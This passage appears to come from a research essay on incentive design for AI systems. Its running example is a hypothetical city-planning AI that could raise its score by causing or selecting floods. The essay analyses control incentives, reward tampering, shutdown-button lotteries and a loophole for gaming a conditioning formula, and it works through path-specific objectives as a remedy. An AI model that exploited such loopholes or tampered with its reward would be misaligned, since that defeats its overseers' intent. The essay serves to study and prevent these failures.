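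Hurka has a separate principle that attitudes should be proportional to their objects, so a pain five times as intense should distress us five times as much. Pinsent, in *Commentary*, calls a paper by Glen Pettigrove a "powerful broadside" against this idea. Rejecting proportionality would not refute the comparative principle, because an attitude could be out of proportion to its object and still be worth less than it. Proportionality does affect the score's design, though. If the city measured how strong people's compassion was, not just whether they felt it, worse suffering would earn more points, and the penalty for hardship would have to grow with its severity.

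### A crowd of onlookers

The comparative principle compares one attitude with its own object, whereas an optimizer adds up everything that its action brings about. Suppose one resident suffers a pain with a value of −1, and twenty neighbours each feel compassion with a value of +0.1. Each neighbour's compassion is worth only a tenth of its object, well within Hurka's limit. The total is nevertheless

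−1 + 20 · 0.1 = +1.

The optimizer would choose this over a day on which nothing happened. In the planner's units, where a response earns one point, the penalty for this pain is 10, far above the threshold of 1, but the neighbours' responses earn 20. Eleven neighbours would be enough to outweigh the penalty, and a televised disaster has millions of onlookers. A safe penalty therefore has to exceed the total value of all the responses that a single hardship can bring out, and nobody knows that total in advance.

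Hurka states the principle in *Value Theory* for a single attitude and its object, and does not discuss a crowd there. He does discuss how to combine values across people, and finds problems with every method. Simple addition implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. The crowd raises a similar problem, because many small goods outweigh one great evil. Averaging, the usual alternative, does not help, because the same twenty-one people exist whether or not the pain occurs, and their average is 1/21 with the pain and zero without it. Giving extra weight to intense pain, which Hurka mentions as a plausible amendment to hedonism, only raises the number of onlookers needed to outweigh it. If the pain counted three times over, it would take 31 onlookers.

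Moore may have an answer, because he says that where the evil is real, the *total state of things* is never good on the whole. Read literally, this includes the onlookers. Under his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so one could deny that twenty people's compassion for one pain is worth twenty times one person's. But the principle allows almost any total, so someone still has to specify the total.

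An onlooker's compassion may not even count as a gain. Hurka thinks that compassionate distress is good as compassion and evil as pain, which is why we sometimes keep bad news from our friends. Suppose the +0.1 is made up of +0.3 for the compassion and −0.2 for the distress. Hiller objects that Hurka's base clauses and recursive clauses both apply to the same feeling, which is not how recursive definitions normally work, and he offers two ways to fix this. In the first, the base clause no longer covers pain about another person's pain, so compassionate distress is simply good. Each neighbour then adds 0.3, and the total rises to +5. In the second, all pain is evil and the clauses about hating good and hating evil are removed, so each neighbour subtracts 0.2 and the total falls to −5. Hiller suggests that we may think of such distress as good only because it tends to accompany helping people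 and wishing them well.

The city could avoid this dispute by limiting how much any one hardship can add to the score. It might count at most one response per hardship, as the running example does, or count each additional onlooker half as much as the one before. With halving, the compassion for a single pain would always total less than 0.2, however large the crowd. A penalty above the limit would then remove the incentive. But the score would no longer reflect what each response is worth, because the tenth neighbour's compassion would add almost nothing just for coming after nine others. The limit would be reasonable as a safety measure, but it is hard to justify as a measure of compassion's value.

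### Does the value belong to the hardship, the response or the pair?

So far the score has had one term for the response and another for the hardship. Moore's view suggests that the two should not be fully separate, since a pain that someone pities may have a different value from the same pain in isolation. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) offers a way to decide from the causal graph which terms a score should contain.

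Vassend begins with the value of x given y, which is what x adds once y is already there:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

He then proposes that value runs through a causal graph in the opposite direction to probability. We predict an event from its causes, but we value it partly for its effects. Taking a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, because the pill relieves headaches. If the pill turned out to have no effect, its value should no longer depend on whether the person has a headache. More exactly, once we hold a variable's immediate effects (its "children" in the graph) fixed, the value the variable adds should not depend on anything else except its causes.

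If a score obeys this condition, it splits into one term for each variable given its children. In the planner's graph, hardship and support each have one child, the response, and the response has no children apart from the score itself. Leaving out the decision for the moment, the total is

u(H, S, V) = u(V) + u(H | V) + u(S | V).

The formula therefore has one term for the response alone and another for hardship *given* the response, which can depend on both. The raw count sets the second term to zero. A flat penalty sets it to −c for a resident who meets hardship, whether or not they respond well. The formula also lets the city set different penalties for a flood that someone meets well and a flood that someone meets badly. The first term could be the value of compassion towards an imaginary evil, as in Moore's case of the theatre. Without even an imaginary object, it would be strange to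 ask what compassion is worth.

Writing the score this way gives a more general test than the threshold of 1. Suppose a resident who meets no hardship scores zero. If hardship scores below zero whether the response is good or bad, then each hardship has a negative expected value for every q, and causing one can't raise the planner's expected score. How we divide the total between response and hardship makes no difference to the planner.

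The last term, the value of support given the response, is zero if training has no value of its own. The condition also implies that, once we know how a resident responded, the badness of the flood should not depend on whether they had training. But training could make a flood less frightening even for people who would have behaved equally well without it. In Vassend's framework, the graph would then be incomplete because it omits fear, a common effect of hardship and support. His condition applies only to graphs that include all such common effects.

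If we put the decision back into the objective, we can give it a value term too, which depends on the hardship and support that follow. The city could use this term to penalize the planner for wrecking the defences without penalizing it for storms. But a large penalty of this kind would work like the ban on causing harm, and the defences would stay unrepaired.

Vassend argues that his condition is reasonable in many decisions but does not claim that it always holds. The condition restricts the form of a score without supplying the numbers, so the city cannot use it to set the size of the penalty on hardship. It also does not remove the incentive. His procedure for drawing influence diagrams would give the planner one utility node with an arrow from V, and another with arrows from both H and V. In either case, a path still runs from the decision through hardship to the score.

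### Success rates

The city could divide by hardship instead of subtracting it, and score the planner on the *share* of residents in hardship who respond well. In the running example, this share averages q, as long as someone meets hardship. "Support", "prevent and support" and "cause and support" all score 70%, and the actions without training all score 50%. The planner can therefore raise its score by training people but not by changing the defences. The graph still has a path through hardship, but the number of hardships cancels out of the formula, so there is no control incentive on hardship, as the city wanted.

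The result depends on the assumption that everyone copes equally well. Suppose no one has had training, and the 10 residents who meet hardship are 5 sturdy people, who respond well with probability 0.9, and 5 fragile people, who do so with probability 0.1. The expected number of good responses is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, so the rate is 50%. Now the planner floods 30 more sturdy people. The expected number becomes 35 · 0.9 + 5 · 0.1 = 32, out of 40. The rate rises to 80%, even though nobody has become better at coping and four times as many people face hardship.

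The arithmetic behind this is close to that of a penalty. If N people are in hardship and the current rate is r, adding a person whose chance of responding well is p changes the expected rate by

(p − r) / (N + 1).

This is positive whenever p is greater than r. A success rate therefore acts like a penalty on hardship equal to the current average, and if people differ, someone is usually above that average. A fixed penalty above 1 would at least have protected the sturdy residents.

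The same formula determines whom the planner will protect. Shielding the 5 fragile people raises the rate from 50% to 90%, so the planner will protect them, and they will be better off. Shielding the 5 sturdy people instead lowers the rate to 10%, so the planner will leave them in the flood even if protecting them takes no resources. Hurka notices a similar problem with averaging in ethics. If we judged a world by the average intensity of its pains, adding a pain milder than the average would make the world better, which is implausible.

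Besides choosing people who cope well, the planner can choose hardships that are easy to cope with. Suppose it closes a road for an hour, inconveniencing the 90 residents who are not in trouble, and 99% of them take it well. Including the original 10, the success rate across all 100 residents is about 94%. The city could refuse to count hardships below a certain severity, but then the planner would gain by producing hardships just above that level.

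A better remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each kind of person and each kind of hardship, and combine the rates with weights that the planner cannot change. If sturdy and fragile residents each have a weight of one half, the score is 50% both before and after the extra flood, because the rates within the two groups are still 90% and 10%. This removes the incentive only if the groups are fine enough. If some sturdy residents respond well 85% of the time and others 95%, the planner can raise the group's rate by flooding the residents who respond better. But finer groups contain fewer people, so it is more likely that nobody in some of them meets hardship.

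A group without any hardship has no success rate, since there is nothing to divide by. This problem arises even in the original example, where each of the 100 residents has a 2% chance of meeting hardship after prevention. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The city has to decide in advance what score a year without hardship will get, and its decision changes what the planner does.

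| Score for a year without hardship | Support | Prevent and support | Cause and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 61% | 70% |
| 100% | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If a year without hardship scores zero, prevention lowers the expected score, so the planner leaves the defences unrepaired. It even very slightly prefers wrecking them, because under "support" there is about a 1 in 38,000 chance that nobody meets hardship. If a year without hardship scores 100%, the planner gains by preventing hardship and would gain most by eliminating it. The three actions have the same expected score only if such a year scores 70%. That is the right figure because 70% of these residents would have responded well if the flood had reached them, but the city couldn't work this out from a year in which the flood reached nobody, since there would be no responses to measure.

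## How can an objective credit the response while ignoring changes in hardship?

Penalties and success rates both use the hardship that actually occurs, so the planner can still gain by choosing how much of it occurs or whom it reaches. Instead, the city could work out which residents would have met hardship if the planner had not intervened, about 10 in 100, and score every action as if exactly those residents had met it. Training would still raise the score, because those 10 residents would be more likely to respond well. Wrecking or repairing the defences would not change the score.

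### Ignoring an effect through one channel

The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor made an early proposal of this kind. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a 2016 blog post, Taylor formalized Olah's idea that a system could choose its action A to maximize the utility of an outcome C while ignoring any effect A has on C through another quantity B. If B is the source code of the program that computes the system's reward, the system has no reason to rewrite that code.

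The post uses two lotteries over actions, d and d′, and defines

v_d(d′) = E[ U(C) ].

This average is taken over A drawn from d and A′ drawn from d′, where A determines B, and A′ and B together determine C. A lottery d is optimal if no d′ gives a higher average while d still determines B. The system therefore compares its options given the B its own behaviour produces.

Taylor's test case is a system with a shutdown button. It can shut itself down, press the button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which someone presses the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, the utility is 10 for shutting down, 5 for pressing the button and 0 for the other two actions. No single action is optimal. If the system shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and in that case making ten paperclips would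 have been better. If it makes ten paperclips, someone presses the button, and in that case shutting down would have been better. Only a lottery between these two actions passes the test. If the probability of a press is p, shutting down is worth 10p and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − p), so the system is indifferent when p is one half.

For the planner, B is hardship. Training raises the number of good responses at any level of hardship, so all three actions that include training are optimal, "cause and support" among them. The problem is worse if training also subtracts points, say 5. A planner that floods the city then provides training because the good responses it adds are worth 8 points, while a planner that leaves the defences alone does not, because they would be worth only 2. Both policies pass Taylor's test, which does not rank them, so the planner can use a flood it caused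 as its reason for the training.

A reply to the post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested using a separate lottery over actions, which the system does not optimize, to determine B. In a diagram, this cuts the arrow from A to B. Taylor's version has no such fixed reference, but a fixed lottery has problems too. One commenter pointed out that its actions may be nothing like the system's real behaviour. If the lottery picks actions at random, and random actions never lead anyone to press the button, the system will be confident that the button is unpressed and will make no effort to check.

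Another commenter found a loophole in the reply's formula, which conditions on B when it should intervene on B. A system could enter a real lottery and press the button whenever it loses. If the button is unpressed, the system must have won, and the formula gives the unpressed case its usual weight however unlikely a win is. A planner scored this way could arrange for floods to reach only sturdy residents, since a resident in trouble would then probably respond well. To close the loophole, the objective has to set hardship by intervention, separately for each resident, using tools from an older part of causal theory.

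### Path-specific effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, worked out how to measure the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths. One of the examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still help. To find out, we give each patient the drug but only as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without it. If x is treatment, x* is no treatment, Z is the aspirin and Y is recovery, the answer is

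Y_{x, Z_{x*}} − Y_{x*}.

Pearl calls this the natural direct effect. Setting headaches to zero would be different, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those. Removing the planner's influence on hardship likewise leaves the storms in place.

In a larger diagram the effect may have many routes. Pearl's method then works on the inputs to the functions:

1. Choose a reference action, and mark the arrows along which the effect may travel.
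2. Compute every variable under the reference action. These are the reference values.
3. Compute everything again under the new action, with the same chance terms. Where an arrow has a mark, the function at its head receives the new value. Where it has none, the function receives the reference value.
4. Subtract the reference value of the outcome from its new value.

*Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) applies these effects to fairness and describes what is done along the unmarked paths as "turning the treatment off".

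For the planner, the reference action can be "leave things alone", with every arrow marked except D → H. The function for hardship then receives "leave things alone" whatever the planner does, while the function for support receives the planner's real action.

Under "cause and support", a resident with a hardship ticket of 25 and a response ticket of 60 is flooded and responds well. Pearl's calculation keeps the cut-off for hardship at 10, so the resident counts as dry and V = 0. Under "prevent and support", a neighbour with a hardship ticket of 5 and the same response ticket stays dry, because with the repaired defences only tickets up to 2 still mean trouble. The calculation again uses a cut-off of 10, so the neighbour counts as flooded, and V = 1 because the training makes response tickets up to 70 succeed. The score therefore credits the neighbour with a good response to a flood that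 never came. How anyone could find out about such a response is a separate problem.

Over 100 residents, the effect of "cause and support" through support alone is

100 · 0.10 · 0.7 − 100 · 0.10 · 0.5 = 2.

Its total effect, compared with leaving things alone, is 28 − 5 = 23. The remaining 21 points are the same ones that the test for a control incentive traced to the planner's effect on hardship. They match because, as Pearl proves, the total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the loss from returning the mediator (here, hardship) to its reference value after the change. The 21 points include the 6 responses that need both the flood and the training, so the planner gets no credit for training the people it has flooded.

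The method can also separate routes that share a variable. Suppose again that the crews who maintain the flood walls also run the training, and that taking them off the walls raises hardship from 10% to 15%. The diagram now has an arrow from S to H, so the planner's decision can affect hardship through support. The city must leave this arrow unmarked too. Support then has two values in the same calculation. The function for the response uses the real training, while the function for hardship uses the training under the reference action, which is none. An intervention that fixed S at one value could not separate the routes this way. With the shared crews, "support" actually produces 15 · 0.7 = 10.5 good responses, but its score is still 7.

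### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned Pearl's measure into an objective for a system to maximize. They were concerned with delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their standard example is a person's political beliefs. A state can be hard to reward because people disagree about how to rank its values, because the law forbids rewarding it, or because the designers can't describe the ranking well enough. Hardship has the last of these problems, as the city found when it looked for a penalty of the right size. A planner that controls the flood defences can also easily make hardship worse on purpose.

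Their definition of the path-specific objective for an action a is

U^{G′,ā}_{π,a}(ε) = SE_{G′}(a, ā; U, ε), computed in the model M_{π,ā}.

- ā is the default action, which plays the part of Pearl's reference action.
- G′ is the diagram with only the marked arrows.
- π is the policy that the system expects to follow in its later decisions.
- ε stands for the values of the chance terms.
- SE is the path-specific effect on the total utility U.

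M_{π,ā} is the model in which the system takes the default action now and follows π afterwards. Their Proposition 1 puts the objective in a simpler form. Up to a constant, it equals

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε),

where Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been under the default action. So the rule is to score each action as if the delicate state had its default value. The constant is the expected utility of the default action, which is 5 points for the planner. It is the same for every action and makes no difference to which one is best.

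With "leave things alone" as the default, baseline hardship is 0.10, and the six actions score as follows. The last column gives the expected number of responses that the score counts and that actually happen.

| Action | Good responses that happen | Score | Counted responses that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Support | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Prevent | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Prevent and support | 1.4 | 7 | 1.4 |
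| Cause | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Cause and support | 28 | 7 | 7 |

Support earns 2 points wherever it appears. Causing hardship and preventing it both earn nothing.

A short proof shows that the incentive is gone. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram in which each time step has an action, a delicate state and a "robust" state that contains everything else. From the current decision onwards, G′ leaves out the arrows from each action and each robust state to the next delicate state. The arrows from the robust states would otherwise let the action influence the delicate state indirectly, as the shared crews did. After these cuts, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, which rules out a control incentive by the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues.

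The formula follows from the same cuts. Every function that takes the delicate state as an input now receives Z_ā, and nothing else in the model has changed. A system that maximizes the path-specific objective in the real world therefore makes the same choices as a system that maximizes the ordinary score in a world without those arrows. That is why we can read its incentives from the diagram with the cuts, which for the planner is

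```
D → S      S → V
H → V      V → U
```

In the modified model, hardship still affects the response, but the decision no longer affects hardship. We can check this with the definition of the incentive. Every optimal policy scores 7, and the score stays at 7 if we replace hardship with what it would have been under another action, because hardship is the same under every action.

In the real city, the planner can still wreck the defences. "Support", "prevent and support" and "cause and support" tie at 7, so the objective gives the planner no reason to choose the one that keeps people dry. If wrecking and repairing both took labour, and the planner also had to save labour, it would do neither. Whether hardship stays low under such a planner depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at a state are unlikely to harm it.

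Unlike the success rate, this objective also doesn't reward the planner for changing which residents get into trouble. With the same 5 sturdy and 5 fragile residents in trouble by default, the expected score is 5. It stays at 5 if the planner shields the fragile residents, or if it floods 30 more sturdy ones, because none of those 30 would have been in trouble by default. The city can now keep the planner from raising its score by causing floods without knowing how good a response is compared with how bad a flood is.

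An objective that ignores changes in hardship does not penalize them. Researchers have studied such penalties as a way to avoid side effects, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys them. They usually subtract λ · d from the ordinary reward, where d is the distance between the actual state and a baseline state, and λ sets how much that distance matters. If the penalty were one point for each resident by which hardship departs from the baseline of 10, the planner would lose 8 points for preventing floods.

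Such a penalty can also encourage a system to undo its own good work. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a system earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back because that brings the world closer to the baseline. A planner with a similar penalty might flood streets that another of its projects had incidentally kept dry. The path-specific objective creates neither problem because it does not reward staying near the baseline. It uses baseline hardship only to value the planner's other effects.

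### Three ways to fill in the default

Someone still has to decide what hardship would have been by default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three methods, which give quite different accounts of ordinary hardship when applied to a city.

They consider a *policy baseline* the most principled. The designer names a policy that people trust and simulates how the delicate state would develop under it. For the planner, that policy might be to leave things alone, which gives a baseline hardship of 10%, or to keep up the repairs that a careful predecessor had been making, which could give 2%. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a system that stops acting while driving a car on a highway will probably crash. If the planner also ran the city's pumps, doing nothing would mean letting them stop, and baseline hardship might be 40%.

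A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, without simulating anyone's policy. Suppose the flood records show the share of residents in hardship growing by a tenth each year as the walls age. If the share starts at 10%, the city would use 11% for next year and 12.1% for the year after. The value of training would rise in proportion, from 2 points to 2.2 and then 2.42.

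The simplest method is to use a *fixed state*. The designer records the state's present value and uses it for the whole future, which is reasonable if the state changes little. But hardship from floods changes a lot. If the city recorded it in a dry spring when nobody was in trouble, the objective would give no credit for training for the autumn storms. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) similarly criticizes penalties that use the starting state as their baseline, since these can count natural changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands, against a system.

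A fixed baseline can also tie an objective to a pattern that no longer holds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this danger for preferences. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and keeps maximizing that. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would have come to question them later. A fixed hardship baseline can similarly direct help to the people who needed it when the baseline was set. Suppose 8 northern and 2 southern residents are in trouble today, a new river channel will reverse these numbers next year, and the city can train only one district. Based on today's numbers, training the north scores 1.6 points and training the south scores 0.4, so the planner trains the north even though the floods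 are about to move south.

If the designer fills in the hardship that the planner's actual policy produces, the objective is the same as the ordinary one, and "cause and support" scores 28 again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the value filled in not depend on anything downstream of the action. A city could easily break this condition by accident. Suppose it scores each year's training against the previous year's actual hardship, and the planner maximizes the total over two years. If the planner trains residents in both years and leaves the defences alone, the total is 7 + 7 = 14. If it also wrecks the defences in the first year, that year still scores 7, but the baseline for the second year is now 40%, so that year scores 28 and the total is 35.

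The definition prevents the planner from gaining by wrecking the defences, because it evaluates each decision against one default future. In the first year, the planner uses a default of 10% for both years, so wrecking the defences gains nothing in either. In the second year, it calculates again from the city's current state. If a storm or the planner's own blunder has broken the walls by then, the default is 40% and training is worth 8 points. If the city never revised the default, the planner would have no reason to help residents whose hardship it had caused.

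Several earlier proposals amount to choosing a baseline for one delicate state. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues classify this "frozen preference model" as a fixed state. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) aim to protect the reward function itself. One of their designs uses the current reward function to evaluate future outcomes, which is also a fixed state. Another uses the reward function that would have resulted if the system had followed a fixed safe policy, which is a policy baseline. "Decoupled approval", which bases the reward on a different action from the one the system took, is a policy baseline whose default is a new sample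 from the system's own policy. Taylor's proposal is another example, although it mostly concerns single decisions and does not separate delicate from robust state.

### The baseline decides what support is worth

With a baseline hardship of h̄, the score of an action is 100 · h̄ · q. Training raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, so it adds 20 · h̄ points to the score.

| Baseline hardship | Score without training | Score with training | Value of training |
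|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 28 | 8 |

At any baseline above zero, the planner prefers training to no training and is indifferent to anything it might do to the defences. The size of the baseline matters once training competes with other spending, as it would in a real budget. Suppose the city can afford either the training or a clinic that it values at 5 points. At a baseline of 0.10 the planner builds the clinic, and at 0.40 it pays for the training. Whoever sets the baseline therefore decides how much courage counts against the city's other goals, without stating that weight explicitly.

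A bad default distorts this objective and an impact penalty in different ways. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that a system is not penalized for side effects that would also occur in the baseline, so if the pumps stop in the default, a planner that let the streets flood would not be penalized. Under the path-specific objective, the planner never gains from a flood, however bad the default is. But in a city where 10% meet hardship, a bad default makes training look four times as valuable as it is, so the planner puts more money into it.

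A better model of the city could correct a forecast of what would happen under a given default policy, but it could not determine which policy ought to be the default. Carroll and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared eight ways of judging a system that can change people's preferences. All eight either led to undesirable influence or were so averse to risk as to be impractical. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematical example can seem alarming or benign depending on the story that goes with it, which suggests that the formal structure alone may not identify the right standard. Here, the same baseline of 40% could describe a planner that inherits ruined walls and has no money to mend them, in which case training for many floods is sensible, or a planner whose designers forgot about the pumps.

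If the trusted default policy prevents all hardship, such as flooding, the baseline is zero, so every action scores zero and the planner has no reason to train anyone. Pearl describes a similar medical case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment helps only if the patient takes aspirin. If we hold aspirin use at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, even though the treatment and aspirin work well together.

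Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, ran into a related problem when they trained agents on two tiny games as a proof of concept. In both, a signaller knows something that the other player does not, and the objective blocks the signaller's influence on that player's decision. In one game, the signaller defends or retreats, earning 2 points if the other player does not attack and 1 point for the move that suits its true strength. With the influence blocked, only the 1 point still depends on what the signaller does, and it learns to act honestly. In the other game, the signaller earns points only through the other player's bet. With that influence blocked, it gains nothing from any signal, so all its policies are equally good and it learns nothing. For the planner, the route through support remains open on the diagram even at a baseline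 of zero, but every effect along it is multiplied by zero.

The table of the six actions shows a further limit on objectives of this kind. The score counts a response that really happens only if hardship reaches the resident both in the baseline and in fact, so the expected number of such responses can't exceed 100 · h̄ · q, whatever the planner does. "Cause and support" leads to 28 good responses, but the score counts only 7 of them. "Prevent and support" also scores 7, but only 1.4 of those responses happen. The other 5.6 are responses that residents would have made if the repairs hadn't kept them dry.

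The city could avoid a zero by choosing the level of hardship. Pearl distinguishes the natural direct effect from a *controlled* direct effect, which fixes the aspirin dose at a level the investigator chooses. Similarly, the city could score training as if 10% of residents met hardship, even where the default policy would leave nobody in trouble. Training would again be worth 2 points. In a year without floods, though, every response in the score would be hypothetical, and the planner would earn points for how ready the residents were.

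## How can a response be scored when the hardship did not happen?

The city must add the 5.6 good responses that residents would have made to floods that never came in order to score "prevent and support". Scoring "cause and support" requires discarding 21 of the 28 good responses that happen, but the city cannot tell from its records which of the 40 residents in trouble would have been in trouble anyway.

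In the running example, everyone copes equally well, so the city can calculate the score by multiplying the success rate among residents who did meet hardship, 70%, by the baseline of 10. This method fails when people differ. Suppose again that 5 sturdy and 5 fragile residents would be in trouble by default, so the correct score without training is 5. If the planner shields only the fragile residents, the observed success rate is 90% and the city calculates a score of 9. The planner can't influence the baseline hardship, but it gains 4 points by choosing whom to leave in the flood, which raises the estimated response. It could gain points the same way under a success rate.

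### What experiments could tell the city

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. A quantity is identifiable from experiments if any two causal models that have the same graph and agree on the result of every possible experiment also agree on that quantity. If two such models disagree about it, more experiments cannot show which is right.

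For the planner's basic graph, the score is identifiable. The city needs the share of residents who meet hardship under the default action, and the chance that a trained resident responds well when hardship comes:

100 · P(H = 1 | do(default)) · P(V = 1 | do(H = 1), support) = 100 · 0.10 · 0.7 = 7.

Measuring the second number by experiment would mean training some residents and flooding a few of them at random, which would be unethical. Estimating it from the city's ordinary records requires further assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists three that researchers use for a similar effect. For the city, positivity means that some residents of every kind have met hardship, both with training and without. Sequential ignorability means that there are no unmeasured common causes, such as poverty that affects both who gets flooded and who copes. This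 assumption fails if a planner shields fragile residents and the city has not recorded who is fragile. Cross-world independence concerns variables in different hypothetical worlds. For example, whether a resident would have been in trouble by default must not help predict how that resident would respond after training.

### A variable that needs two values

Avin and colleagues illustrate the difficult case with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. The drug, the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the painkillers all affect survival directly, but the headaches do not. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the drug would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. Experiments can answer this question, but not the same question about antibiotics. Pneumonia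 affects survival directly, which the researcher wants to count, and also through the antibiotics, which the researcher wants to exclude. The calculation therefore needs both the pneumonia a patient would have with the drug and the pneumonia the same patient would have without it, and nobody can observe both.

A variable like pneumonia is called a recanting witness. A counted path leads from the cause to the witness, and both a counted path and an excluded path lead from the witness to the outcome. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that the witness gets this name because it "changes the story" between one path and the other.

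The proof begins with two small models. A cause Z and a variable R are each 0 or 1, and the chance term for R takes three equally likely values.

| Chance term | R in model 1 (Z = 0, Z = 1) | R in model 2 (Z = 0, Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, R is 1 two thirds of the time when Z is 0 and one third of the time when Z is 1, so every experiment gives the same results for both. But changing Z always changes R in model 1, and does so only a third of the time in model 2. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on this difference. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot identify the effect whenever there is a witness, and that they can identify it when there is no witness and the chance terms are independent.

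Coaching can put the planner in this position. Suppose a course makes residents bolder. Boldness (B) helps people respond well to trouble, and the city wants to count this effect. But boldness also leads them to take on harder things, such as joining a rescue crew, and the city wants to exclude the extra hardship this brings.

```
Counted:    D → B → V
Excluded:   D → B → H → V
```

To score the course, the city needs to know how bold each resident would be both with and without coaching. It uses their boldness without coaching to work out their baseline hardship, and their boldness with coaching to work out their response.

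Two invented towns of 100 people each, Easton and Weston, show how much can depend on this. Bold people meet hardship with probability 0.5 and respond well with probability 0.9. For timid people, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. In both towns, 20 people are bold without the course and 60 are bold with it. In Easton, the original 20 stay bold and 40 timid people become bold. In Weston, the original 20 learn from the course how much can go wrong and become timid, while 60 timid people become bold.

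| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses that happen without the course | 13 | 13 |
| Good responses that happen with the course | 29 | 29 |
| Score without the course | 13 | 13 |
| Score with the course, at baseline hardship | 14.6 | 11.4 |

By default, 10 of the originally bold people and 8 of the originally timid people meet hardship. With the course, those 10 originally bold people are all still bold in Easton but all timid in Weston. The course therefore adds 1.6 points in Easton and subtracts 1.6 in Weston. A planner should run the course in Easton but not in Weston, and could not learn from any trial of the course which town it was in.

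The same crews maintained the flood walls and ran the training, so support had the same two roles here. This caused no difficulty because the city knew how much training each action would provide, so it knew both values.

Farquhar and colleagues cite the theorem when they discuss plans with several time steps, but they reverse it. They write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* node of this kind. The original proofs show that it is not identifiable when there *is* one, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the theorem the same way. The reversal seems to be a wording mistake, because Farquhar and colleagues then explain that their own effects are not identifiable by giving an example of such a node. It is the robust state just after the first action, which influences later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. Only effects over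 a single time step avoid this problem. A planner whose training this year changes how people live next year would usually face it.

### Assumptions that would settle the score

Avin and colleagues point out that the problem disappears in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a chance term. The planner's model can't be linear, because a good response requires hardship. The number of responses is the number of people in trouble multiplied by how well they cope, and the disagreement between Easton and Weston comes entirely from this multiplication.

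Knowledge about the course itself would help more. If the city knew that the course never makes anyone less bold, it could rule out Weston, and the score would be 14.6. It could also measure everyone's boldness before the course, if it assumed that boldness would have stayed the same without it. Without either assumption, the city can still calculate that the score lies between 11.4 and 14.6, depending on how many of the original 20 stay bold. Doing without the course scores 13, which falls within that range, so the planner still can't tell which option scores higher.

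A designer could also assume that a resident's coached boldness is independent of their uncoached boldness. Then 12 of the original 20 would be bold after the course, and the score would be about 13.3. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers can assume such counterfactual independence in simulated environments. A designer can also simulate the same resident twice with the same chance terms, once with the course and once without, and record both values of boldness. The result is exact for the simulated city. But a simulator of Easton and a simulator of Weston would both reproduce every trial that a real city had run, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

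Statisticians have looked for substitutes that are easier to estimate. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) defines new effects in which a "recanting twin" replaces the witness in some places. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats the original effects as generally impossible to identify without stronger assumptions. The city could similarly combine each resident's baseline hardship with the coached boldness of a resident drawn at random. This gives 13.3 in both towns, so the planner would run the course in Weston, where it makes the people most likely to be in trouble worse at coping. The city can measure this substitute, but it no longer describes how people would respond to their own hardships.

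*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals and restates such questions so that future randomized trials could test them. For the city, this suggests splitting the course into one half that teaches people how to cope and another that encourages them to take on harder things. If the first half does not change people's choices, a trial of that half measures the effect the city wants. This seems the best solution where it is possible, although some courses may teach people to cope *by* making them bolder.

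### When skill and hardship always come together

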